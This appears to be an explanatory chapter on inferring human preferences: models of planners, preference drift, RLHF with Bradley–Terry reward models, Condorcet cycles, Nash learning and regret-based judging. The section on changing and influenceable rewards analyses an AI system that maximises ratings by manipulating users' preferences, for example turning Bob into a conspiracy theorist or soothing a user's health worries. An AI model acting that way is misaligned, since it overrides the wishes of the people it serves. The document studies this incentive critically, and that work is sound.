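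The main tests took place in a grid world where players move around obstacles and carry coloured blocks. Jha and colleagues wrote ten scripts, such as patrolling the grid or collecting all the green blocks, and generated 1,000 sequences of actions from them. They also asked ten people to act out the scripts from a description, without seeing the code. In both cases, ROTE predicted the next action and the next several significantly better than three alternatives: a neural network trained to imitate players, a language model asked directly, and a system that combines a language model with inverse planning. Its accuracy was up to 50% higher than theirs across the tests.

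A further 25 people tried to predict what the human players would do next, and overall they were about as accurate as ROTE. ROTE did better on mechanical rules such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but people were much better at predicting players who patrolled clockwise or moved all the pink blocks to a corner. Jha and colleagues used a language model with 16 billion parameters, small by late-2026 standards, and suggest that a stronger one might close the gap.

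The human data probably suit ROTE unusually well, because the players were following instructions that the researchers had first written as programs. People acting on their own wishes may be less orderly. Even with these players, ROTE predicted best when its programs didn't have to follow a strict script. In a household simulator, where the agents were language models that did chores and couldn't see everything, forcing the programs into a rigid form made the predictions significantly worse.

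ROTE predicts what a person will do but doesn't infer a reward. One of its programs might correctly predict that Fred will light a cigarette after every coffee, but it wouldn't show whether he wants to smoke.

### What the inference costs

A richer model of the planner gives the observer more possibilities to consider. The simplest approach is enumeration, in which the observer works out the best actions for every goal from every situation before the person starts to move. Each later step needs little more than a lookup. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' timings show when this is worthwhile. The softmax columns are for the observer without advance knowledge, and the averages per step include a share of the set-up time.

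| Problem | SIPS set-up | SIPS average per step | Softmax set-up | Softmax average per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 13 s | 2.6 s | 2.2 s | 0.16 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3.3 s | 0.86 s | 3,326 s | 154 s |
| Block Words | 21 s | 4.2 s | 687 s | 64 s |
| Intrusion Detection | 375 s | 28 s | 18,038 s | 1,069 s |

Planning everything in advance is much faster than SIPS in the taxi problem, which has 125 situations. In the gem game, planning everything in advance takes almost an hour before the first move and still doesn't produce a usable answer. It examines 250,000 situations there, while SIPS examines about 2,100.

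Modelling memory decay makes enumeration impractical even in a small world, because the observer has to consider every way the person's memories might have decayed. According to Zhu and colleagues, the computation needed for exact inference is proportional to |S|ᵗ × t!, where |S| is the number of situations and t is the number of steps. With 20 situations and 10 steps, this is about 4 × 10¹⁹. Their particle filter needs computation proportional to the number of particles times t times |S|. With 11 values of θ and 100 possible memories for each, there are 1,100 particles, and the product is 220,000.

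A particle filter needs little computation because it tracks only a few possible explanations, so it can miss the right one. In the main accuracy tests, SIPS used ten guesses per goal and left out the step that changes guesses partway through. That was enough when the simulated players matched its assumptions. If a person did something that none of the surviving guesses could explain, the filter would need more guesses or a way to generate new ones.

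The third option is to do most of the computing once and reuse it. Zhu and colleagues trained 11 players in advance, one for each value of θ, because training a new one during the inference would take too long. Banerjee and colleagues used the same driving program for every driver and imitated inattention by hiding vehicles from it. Such a program takes up to a day to train on one graphics processor. It took another hour to work out how well the program drives when it sees only one vehicle, for each of 166 vehicles across the ten scenes. After that, estimating one driver's biases took three and a half minutes on a laptop.

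ROTE does most of its computation when the language model writes the programs. This makes it slower than asking a language model directly for a single prediction, but the finished programs can be run repeatedly with almost no further computation. The programs also work in new environments. After watching a scripted player for 20 steps in one grid, ROTE predicted that player's next ten moves in a different grid without writing new programs. Its predictions were less accurate than in the original grid but better than those of the alternatives.

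Reusing a trained planner risks misreading people who behave differently from it. If the planner brakes later than most people do, the observer may mistake a person's earlier braking for a bias in what they notice. The driving experiment couldn't reveal this problem because the same planner was used both to generate the simulated trips and to interpret them.

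## Answers that change because the person has changed

In April, Nadia tells her friend that she would rather live in flat A than flat B. In October she says the opposite. Noise, discounting and limited thought can all produce a contradiction without any change in what a person wants, but Nadia may want something different now. Suppose flat B is free in October and flat A a month later. In June, Nadia heard that A is next door to a nightclub. B has a garden, and she took up gardening over the summer. She has also been using a letting app that earns a bigger commission on B and may have steered her towards it. Her October answer has at least five possible explanations: noise, a preference for moving sooner, the news about the nightclub, her new interest in gardening, and the app's influence. Her friend needs more data to tell which of them apply.

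| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| She slipped | Ask again next week | Usually A |
| She discounts hyperbolically, and B is free sooner | Ask again with both dates a year later | A |
| She learned about the nightclub | Ask which she would choose if the club closed | A |
| She now wants a garden | All three tests above | B each time |
| The app swayed her | Show other users the flats in random order | Fewer of them switch to B |

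The app may have swayed Nadia by telling her about the nightclub, or by showing her gardens until she wanted one. More answers from her can show what changed, but not whether the app caused it. To find that out, the friend needs to know what she would have said without the app, and the nearest substitute is other users' answers.

Asking can also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences had been weak or uncertain. If Nadia has no firm view, asking her every week may lead her to form one.

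### A preference that can flip

Suppose the friend asks Nadia every two weeks from April, and she says A ten times, then B three times. Each answer has an 80% chance of matching her current preference, and the two preferences start out equally likely.

If her preference is fixed, each A multiplies the odds that she prefers A by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each B divides them by 4. After all 13 answers the odds are 4⁷, or about 16,000 to 1 in favour of A. She would have to say B seven more times to bring the odds back to even.

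Now suppose her preference may flip between answers, with probability h = 0.05. If p is the probability that she preferred A at the last answer, the friend first allows for a flip:

p′ = (1 − h)p + h(1 − p)

Then the friend uses the new answer:

new odds for A = p′/(1 − p′) × 4 if she says A, or ÷ 4 if she says B

After ten As, p is 0.983. Allowing for a flip lowers it to 0.935, or odds of about 14 to 1, and the first B cuts the odds to 3.6 to 1.

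| Answer | Odds for A, fixed preference | Odds for A, preference can flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1st A | 4 | 4 |
| 2nd A | 16 | 13 |
| 5th A | 1,024 | 54 |
| 10th A | 1,048,576 | 57 |
| 1st B | 262,144 | 3.6 |
| 2nd B | 65,536 | 0.76 |
| 3rd B | 16,384 | 0.20 |

The odds level off near 57 to 1 because, however often Nadia has said A, there is always a 5% chance that she has changed her mind since. After the three Bs, the odds are about 1 to 5. Adding this model to the program for her answers takes only one extra line, which flips her reward with probability 0.05 before each question.

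The order of the answers matters in the flipping model. If the three Bs had come first, the fixed model would still give 16,000 to 1 in favour of A, but the flipping model would give 57 to 1 in favour of A. A preference in the flipping model also tends to persist, whereas in the simplest mixture model of gambles each answer can come from a fresh ranking.

The conclusion is sensitive to h. If h is 0.01, the odds after the three Bs are almost even. The 13 answers are only about 3.7 times more probable if Nadia's preference can flip (with h = 0.05) than if it is fixed. A friend who starts out fairly sure that it never changes could therefore reasonably treat the Bs as slips. Two more Bs would raise that ratio to about 46.

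Her answer may have flipped because she developed a new taste for gardens, because she heard the news about the nightclub, or because the app influenced her. The model detects that her answers have shifted but does not identify the cause.

### Giving old answers less weight

A cruder approach is to keep the fixed-preference model and give older answers less weight. If each answer counts γ times as much as the next one, then with γ = 0.95 the odds after Nadia's 13 answers are still about 270 to 1 for A. With γ = 0.7 they are 4.5 to 1 against A, close to the flipping model's result. To choose γ, the friend still has to guess how quickly she changes.

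*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of weighting to the comparisons that developers use to train language models. The method requires a timestamp for each answer. Its mathematical guarantee also assumes a known limit on the total drift in preferences and enough data from every period. The experiments simulated drift, for example by labelling early comparisons with one automatic judge and later ones with another. When most of the labels changed and the change was recent, the method predicted current preferences better than methods that ignore time, by up to 20%. When nothing had changed, it did about as well as the standard method.

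*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) uses scores that people give a machine's behaviour as they watch it. Their standards drift, so the method compares only scores given within the same five seconds, and it treats small differences as ties. This assumes that people's standards change little in five seconds, which is more plausible than assuming they stay fixed for the whole session.

Down-weighting all old answers also discounts the ones that are still accurate. Nadia still hates stairs, even though she has become interested in gardens. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) designed a method that increases uncertainty only about the features involved in a surprisingly bad prediction. They tested it on choosing between language-model responses for 1,500 users whose preferences they changed artificially. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that discount all old answers at the same rate.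 But it counts any error larger than the user's recent average as a surprise. This happened in about 40% of interactions, and many of those errors may have been ordinary noise. The researchers also made only some preferences drift, which is the situation the method is designed for.

All of these methods aim to find the person's current preference. If the letting app has persuaded Nadia over the summer to prefer flat B, the methods will learn to recommend B.

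### How often people reverse themselves

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. Participants could complete ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each. In the larger study, whose analysis included 52 people, six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features rearranged to make the repeats harder to recognise.

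When nearly everyone agreed about a case, people almost never changed their answer. On the three controversial cases, they went against their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six cases.

Carelessness doesn't explain this well. A window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds on average in one case, compared with 9.1 for the others). Reversals were more common when a person's other answers implied that they gave the two patients similar priority, as softmax choice with a fixed reward predicts. A reward difference of about 1.8 at β = 1 would produce reversals 14% of the time.

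*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) treats response times as evidence of how strong a preference is, which the choice alone doesn't reveal. If Nadia takes a long time to say B, the friend has more reason to think the options were close for her.

Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people weighed the features. They fitted a separate model to each session, and two models of the same person gave the same answer to about 80% of all possible comparisons. The figure was 73% for models of different people and 89% for models of an imaginary person who always followed one rule. The researchers took the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide. But the gap could be noise, because the imaginary person never made mistakes. Someone with fixed priorities who sometimes made mistakes would also score below 89%.

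A larger study offers better evidence of real change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) put similar questions to 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. Average reversal rates ranged from 6% to 20%, so the 20% error rate in Nadia's example is at the high end. Models fitted to different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Random slips alone wouldn't produce that pattern, because they are as likely after one day as after ten. But the correlation between time apart and agreement was only −0.12, and the study covered less than two weeks.

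People also differed in how they changed. The most consistent group relied on fewer and fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are the better guide, or they may have been getting tired, in which case the earlier ones are. Keswani and colleagues conclude that an individual's choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and suggest asking people for their reasons as well.

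### Someone who is still finding out what they like

A person's choices can also change while their reward stays the same, because they don't yet know what they enjoy. Someone new to films might try documentaries, comedies and musicals before settling on thrillers. The flipping model would represent this as a series of changes in taste.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* sets out the problem formally. On each of T rounds, a learner picks an option and learns its reward. An observer sees the picks but not the rewards, and has to estimate the reward function as the rounds proceed. What the observer can learn depends on what they may assume about the learner.

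One assumption is that the person is a no-regret learner. Regret is the reward they would have earned by always picking the best option, minus what they earned. A no-regret learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so their average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

This tells the observer very little about anything except the favourite. Suppose someone watches a thriller every night. They have zero regret if thrillers are worth 1 to them and everything else is worth 0, but also if they like all genres equally. Their behaviour is identical in both cases, however long the observer watches, so any estimate must be wrong in at least one case by at least half the distance between the two reward functions. The total error therefore grows in proportion to T.

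Finding the learner's favourite option is comparatively easy, because the observer can guess that it is whatever the learner picked last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total regret from following this rule is at most 1 more than the learner's own. This is good enough for recommending a film from someone's favourite genre, but it doesn't help the observer choose another genre when that one is unavailable.

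A softmax learner reveals more, because they keep picking worse options at rates that depend on how much worse they are. In this version the learner chooses by softmax using their current estimate of the rewards, and the estimate approaches the truth over time. The observer counts how often the learner has picked each option and inverts the softmax formula:

r(a) − r(b) = (1/β) × ln(number of times a / number of times b)

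If β is 1 and the person has watched 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries, thrillers are worth about 0.7 more to them than comedies and 1.8 more than documentaries. The person's early experiments distort these counts, but they make up a shrinking share of the total. If the learner's total error grows like √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error per round tends to zero.

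The method works only if the observer knows β, and it recovers only differences between rewards. The guarantee is also weak for options the learner rarely picks, so someone who nearly always picks the best option reveals little about how much they value the others. These are mathematical results with no experiments on people, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* acknowledges that softmax choice doesn't describe how people explore. The method would also do badly if the person's tastes really changed, because it never discounts old choices.

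### Why a system might change what people want

Even if the friend could see exactly what Nadia wanted in April and what she wants in October, it would still be unclear which a helper should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model where a person's reward function can change over time and an AI system's actions can influence that change.

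In one of their examples, a woman with health problems asks an assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order a burger. If the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, its best policy for that goal may be to soothe her worries about her health. She would end up content, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

A second example shows where the incentive comes from. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and his current reward for being shown them is −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, whose reward for each later showing is +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them would break even on the second step and be 100 ahead after the third, so its best policy is to convert him whenever the horizon is longer than two steps.

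Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose a person has two possible reward functions and can't go back after switching. If the system can earn a higher average rating from the changed person than it ever could from the original one, then over a long enough period the best policy is to change them, because the loss from changing them happens once and the gain recurs at every step afterwards.

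Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but creates others. A clickbait headline gets a high rating now but reduces the reader's trust in the system later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

### Which self counts?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a system could have.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
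|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any influence is fine if they end up approving |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can stop them from changing their mind |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the system | It gives up on helping them improve on that, and can still influence them |
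| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often the system can do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Clickbait, and poorer performance |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that somebody picks as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Often the system can do nothing |

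A system that serves a person's initial reward can still have an incentive to influence them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who will hate it if he becomes one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he is. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when such a system learns his reward, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he drifts away.

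Carroll and colleagues count earlier work by Evans and colleagues on correcting for biases as an example of privileged reward. In the donut town, the privileged reward is the undiscounted one, which matches what the walker wants when setting out for the cafe. Privileging one reward is easier to defend there than in Nadia's case, because the walker's tastes never change, while Nadia may be thinking clearly in both April and October.

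ParetoUD is the most cautious objective. It allows a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have scores it at least as high as the system doing nothing. From the policies that pass, it then removes any that another passing policy improves on. This would permit a lesson that every version of Nadia would welcome. In Bob's case, it permits only inaction, because his original self objects to any conversion.

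The numbers alone don't determine which objective is right. Suppose Bob is deciding whether to take piano lessons, which he dreads now but would love once he could play. Many people would want the system to nudge him, even with the same rewards as before. They would judge this case differently because of what they think of pianos and conspiracy theories, which the model doesn't include.

A later judgement seems to deserve more weight when the person has learned something relevant in between. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting people's judgements again after they have seen the consequences, since approval at the time can be misleading. Nadia will know more about flat B after a winter there, but she will also have got used to it, so her approval may be partly habit.

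### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran think it is a mistake to aim for no influence, because any system people use regularly will affect what they want. They describe layers of preference, from passing urges through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values, all of which change with experience. They think the system should try to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within limits on how it changes them.

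They define several of these limits mathematically. For inner coherence, they measure how far the layers of a person's preferences pull in different directions, add this up over time, and require the total to stay below a threshold. An app that got Nadia hooked on browsing flats when she wanted to save money would add to this total. For reflective endorsement, they set a threshold for how much the person at the end would regret how things went. Other limits concern manipulation and the accuracy of people's beliefs.

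This allows more than ParetoUD does, since an earlier self has no veto. But reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward. Bob the conspiracy theorist is glad that somebody converted him, and if the conversion was thorough, his urges, goals and values may all agree. The limit on false beliefs could still rule out his conversion. That limit would not protect Nadia if the app had only shown her beautiful gardens all summer, since everything it showed her was true. Only a limit on how far the app may shift her tastes would apply, and somebody would have to decide where to set it.

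## Comparisons used to train language models

The letting app learned only from Nadia, but the developers of a language model collect answers from many people. They usually show each person a prompt and two responses and ask which is better. They then train the model to produce the kind of response that people chose, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard form of RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model, so it can't represent a cycle. RLHF also adds a new source of cycles, because it combines answers from people who want different things.

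### Fitting a reward to pairs

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get a deposit back from a landlord, and it drafts three responses. A is a short list of steps, B explains the law, and C is a letter ready to send. The developers train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a number r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry formula uses these numbers to predict which of two responses a person will choose. It can leave out β because changing β has the same effect as multiplying every reward by the same number. Training lowers the average of −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the answer a person gave. Each answer pushes the reward of the chosen response up and the other's down, in proportion to 1 − P, the predicted probability of the opposite answer.

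If one person prefers response A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, each response wins once and loses once. If the model starts with equal rewards for all three, the training updates to each reward cancel exactly, and the model keeps predicting that either response in a pair is equally likely to be preferred.

A lopsided cycle causes more trouble. Suppose 100 people judge each pair.

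| Pair | People's answers | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

As with Subject 1's gambles, the ranking depends only on total wins. A wins 130 times, C 100 times and B 70 times, so the model ranks them A, C, B. That ranking contradicts the majority on two of the three pairs, although A, B, C would have contradicted it on only one.

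The developers then train the language model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty of τ times its drift from the original model (measured by KL divergence). When τ is small, the language model exaggerates small differences in reward. The fitted rewards of A and C differ by only 0.42, but at τ = 0.1 the best strategy multiplies the odds of producing A rather than C by about 65, even though most people preferred C.

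Preferences can form a cycle across prompts even when a dataset has only one pair of answers per prompt. People might prefer short lists to legal detail on one prompt, legal detail to ready-made letters on a second, and ready-made letters to short lists on a third. Nobody could find this cycle by looking through the dataset, but a network that generalises across prompts would learn that the three styles are about equally good.

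### Comparisons or scores?

Developers could ask for scores instead, but people find it hard to score consistently. Suppose a judge scores two essays out of 100 with a typical error of 10 points each, and one essay is really 2 points better. The judge will score the better essay higher only 56% of the time. If the judge compares the essays directly, the error may depend on how much they differ rather than on how much there is to assess in each. If the typical error is then 2 points, the judge will pick the better essay 84% of the time.

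Comparisons also allow a training goal that doesn't require the judge to be consistent. Let C(a, b) be how much better the judge thinks action a is than action b, with C(b, a) = −C(a, b). Two agents each propose an action, and the first earns C(a, b) while the second earns C(b, a). At an equilibrium, neither agent can gain by changing its strategy. Even if the judge's preferences form a cycle, such as preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a, neither agent will choose an action clearly worse than another it could think of.

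A judge comparing two written responses can read both, but a judge comparing two actions may want to see their short-term results first. An agent choosing between two emails can send only one, so the judge has to guess what the other would have led to, which adds noise to the comparison.

It is less clear that comparisons reduce error when the judges are language models, which developers often use in place of people. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open models as judges. They rewrote the response a judge had ranked lower to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its content. The judges reversed their preference about 35% of the time when they compared the two responses directly, but only 9% of the time when they scored each on its own.

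In another test, the two responses followed their instructions equally well. The judges gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. A judge that has to compare two equally good texts may choose based on any remaining difference, even an irrelevant one. Comparing may therefore reduce random error while increasing bias. These judges were small or mid-sized models released in 2024, and newer ones may be less affected by irrelevant differences.

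### Three consistent people and a circular group

Nadia, Omar and Priya each have a perfectly consistent ranking of the three responses about the deposit.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | A | B | C |
| Omar | B | C | A |
| Priya | C | A | B |

Nadia and Priya prefer A to B, Nadia and Omar prefer B to C, and Omar and Priya prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a circle, called a Condorcet cycle. Jim's advisor produced the same pattern by ranking meeting places differently on different days.

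In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, when there are no ties, some reward function gives the majority's choice the higher number in every pair if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every set of three responses is enough to rule cycles out.

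The theorem requires the reward to match only the direction of each preference, but the Bradley–Terry model must also match the percentages. If 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the model predicts that 99% will prefer A to C. If only 70% do, the group's preferences still contain no cycle, but no Bradley–Terry reward fits them exactly.

If three people each rank three responses at random, the group's preferences form a cycle one time in 18. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so the same three people would produce between six and seven circular triples on average. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that with three or more judges, the probability of at least one cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This also holds if some responses are more popular than others, provided their popularity stays within fixed limits. Real responses may not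 meet that condition, since almost everyone prefers a helpful answer to gibberish. Cycles are more likely among responses of similar quality.

The available rates measure different things:

- **Single people.** The 14% in Birnbaum's study comes from gambles designed to produce cycles, so the rate for ordinary texts could be quite different.
- **Groups of people.** Liu, Long and colleagues simulated groups with random proportions of the six rankings and found a cycle in about 6% of them. This isn't a measured rate, because real groups don't have random proportions.
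- **Language models as judges.** Tripathi and colleagues found intransitive answers in 10.8% of samples for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

A judge who tossed a coin would give circular answers for 25% of triples, so the Llama rates are substantial. But they don't rule out a consistent reward with noise. A Bradley–Terry judge whose rewards for three responses are spaced one point apart would give circular answers about 13% of the time, equally often in each direction. To show that the cycles are systematic, researchers would have to repeat the questions and check whether the cycles tend to run in the same direction.

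### Clean the data, keep the cycles or split them off

One response is to treat conflicting answers as errors. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million to train a set of Bradley–Terry reward models. People checked a small part of the data, using search engines and other tools. For most of the rest, a recorded answer could stay if an earlier reward model gave it a probability above one half. Otherwise, language models shown similar human-checked examples judged the comparison.

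The best 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million comparisons averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In an earlier experiment, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons had not improved the results. Reversing the answers in the discarded comparisons and adding them back improved the results further, which suggests that many of the original answers were simply mistakes.

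The method would affect cycles even though it doesn't look for them. In the lopsided example, the fitted model gives "C over A" and "B over C" a probability of 40% each, so the filter would treat the majority's answers on both pairs as suspect and accept the minority's. Benchmarks with correct answers would not reveal this problem, because they don't measure whether the filter has removed a legitimate difference in taste. Giving suspect answers less weight, as in the proposal to lower β for biased ones, is a milder version of the same approach.

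Another response is to keep the cycles. In Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a network estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another, without giving either response a reward of its own. Two language models then play a game like the one between the two agents above. Each tries to produce responses that people would prefer to the other's:

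maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

Here π and π′ are the two models' strategies, or how often each model gives each response. In practice, training also penalises drifting from the original model. In the lopsided example, the equilibrium strategy is to give A and B one time in six each, and C two times in three. C does well because B, the only response that beats it, loses heavily to A. No single response would beat this mixture more than half the time. The Bradley–Terry method would have produced A almost every time.

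Later methods make it easier to train a language model to play the game. In self-play preference optimisation, for example, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a preference model estimates how often each would be preferred to the others, and training makes the responses that are preferred more often more likely.

Liu, Long and colleagues show that the equilibrium is a mixture only when no response beats every other by a majority. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. The equilibrium is to always give the fourth, so the large minorities who prefer another response never get it. A mixture may also be a poor compromise. With Nadia, Omar and Priya, it would give each of them their favourite response only a third of the time, while a chatbot that knew who was asking could give it every time.

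Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, split the log-odds of each choice into a reward part and a circular part:

log-odds of i over j = r(i) − r(j) + vᵢᵀ W vⱼ

Each response i has a reward r(i) and a list of numbers vᵢ. W is a table of numbers chosen so that swapping i and j reverses the sign of the last term. In the simplest case, each vᵢ is an arrow of length 1 and the last term is the sine of the angle from one arrow to the other. Three arrows 120 degrees apart then give log-odds of 0.87 at each step of the cycle, so each response beats the next 70% of the time.

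In the lopsided example, an exact split gives rewards of 0.6 for A, 0 for C and −0.6 for B, plus a circular part of 1.0 in favour of the majority on each pair. For A over B, the reward difference of 1.2 plus the circular part gives 2.2, the log-odds of 90%. For C over A, the reward difference of −0.6 plus the circular part gives 0.4, the log-odds of 60%.

Huang and colleagues found small gains on a benchmark of reward models. The average score rose by 1.23 points over the best alternative with a 2-billion-parameter base model and by 0.85 with an 8-billion-parameter one. But the benchmark measures how well reward models tell good responses from bad ones, so it hardly tests whether the circular part describes real cycles. The researchers tested that on cycles they had constructed. Separating the circular part cleanly from the ranking also requires the arrows to average to zero. In the trained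 model they didn't, so the circular part may have absorbed some of the ranking.

Even a perfect split would describe the cycle without explaining it. The same percentages could come from three groups with different tastes or from one group that judges carelessly, and a developer should probably respond differently to each. Telling these cases apart requires a model of how people arrive at their answers.

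### Judging behaviour by its regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, developed such a model for people who compare clips of behaviour, such as a few seconds of a robot moving. Most methods assume that people add up the reward earned during each clip:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = logistic(total reward in clip 1 − total reward in clip 2)

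where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = logistic(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

regret = V\*(start) − (total reward in the clip + V\*(end))

V\*(s) is the reward that perfect behaviour would earn from situation s onward. A clip of perfect behaviour has zero regret, and each mistake increases the regret.

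Suppose a walker is five steps from home and loses 1 point for each step. In clip 1, the walker takes two steps towards home. In clip 2, the walker takes two steps away from home and picks up a coin worth 1 point.

| | Total reward in the clip | V\*(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1: towards home | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Clip 2: away, with a coin | −1 | −7 | −5 − (−1 − 7) = 3 |

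People will prefer clip 2 about 73% of the time if they judge by total reward, but clip 1 about 95% of the time if they judge by regret.

When chance affects the outcome, the regret of each action is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), where Q\*(s, a) is the average reward from taking action a and then behaving perfectly. Someone who buys a bad lottery ticket and wins still has positive regret, because buying it was a bad decision.

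### What unlimited answers would reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited answers about every pair of clips are enough to identify the best behaviour. More than one reward function can fit those answers, but every function that does has the same optimal strategies as the true one.

Judgements of total reward don't always provide this. Suppose all clips are two steps long. Adding 2 points to the reward for every step adds 4 to each clip's total, so every predicted answer stays the same. But the walker who lost 1 point per step now gains 1, so the best strategy is to wander forever. If people judge by regret instead, the same change alters which clips look like mistakes, so the predicted answers would change too.

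Another of their examples involves risk. A safe option earns 0. A gamble either loses 10 or wins some amount w, with equal probability, so it is worth taking only if w is above 10. A judge who goes by total reward and never slips will always prefer a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss, so the answers don't reveal whether w is 9 or 11. A judge who goes by regret will prefer both outcomes of the gamble to the safe option when w is 11, and neither when w is 9. Random slips would make the answers of a judge who goes by total reward more informative, because how often people slip indicates how far apart the rewards are.

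The proof assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. Someone who doesn't know the way home can't tell which clip heads towards it.

### How people judged a delivery van

To test the two models on people, Knox and colleagues taught online participants a game in which a van drives around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. The participants then compared short clips of the van. After removing people who seemed not to understand the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

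The average loss, −log P on answers held back for testing, was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. The typical probability of the answer a person actually gave was about 54% under the total-reward model and 57% under the regret model. This small gain per answer adds up to a difference of roughly 90 in log-likelihood over the whole dataset. The regret model more often learned a reward that led to near-optimal driving when the training set was small, but both models always did when it was large.

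The researchers had taught the participants the reward, so the experiment is a good test of how people turn a known reward into answers. It doesn't show whether people judge by decisions or by prospects, because nothing in the game was random, so a clip with low regret also left the van in a good position.

Two 2023 papers build on the regret model. *Contrastive Preference Learning* uses it to train behaviour directly from comparisons, without first learning a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines the case where people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by total reward. The developer then learns how much each action falls short of the best one and mistakes that for the reward.

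*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) objects that these methods leave out how the behaviour will continue. A walker who takes one step towards home has made no mistake if perfect behaviour follows, but a judge who knows that this walker usually wanders off may rate the clip lower. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to chains of reasoning. They argue that a person who reads half a solution to a maths problem imagines how it will continue, and may prefer a clumsy start that leads towards the answer to a tidy one that doesn't. Their method improved results on maths problems and human preference data. This is only indirect evidence about how people judge, since a training method can work well for other reasons.

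### Getting people to answer as the model assumes

A developer could also change how people answer so that their answers fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the van game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Answers moved towards total reward? | Answers moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
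| Showed the total reward or regret of each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in the van game, then tested a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

Only the last three would be practical, because showing people the regret requires already knowing the reward. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. The untrained group in that experiment was also closer to the regret model than the trained group was to the total-reward model, which left less room for improvement.

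In the last experiment, the ordinary question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved answers slightly towards total reward, while asking which showed better decision-making had no clear effect on how well the regret model fit the answers. The researchers then added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could end badly. They asked a new group which path they would prefer to start with, hoping to make people think about where the van ended up, but the answers moved significantly towards regret.

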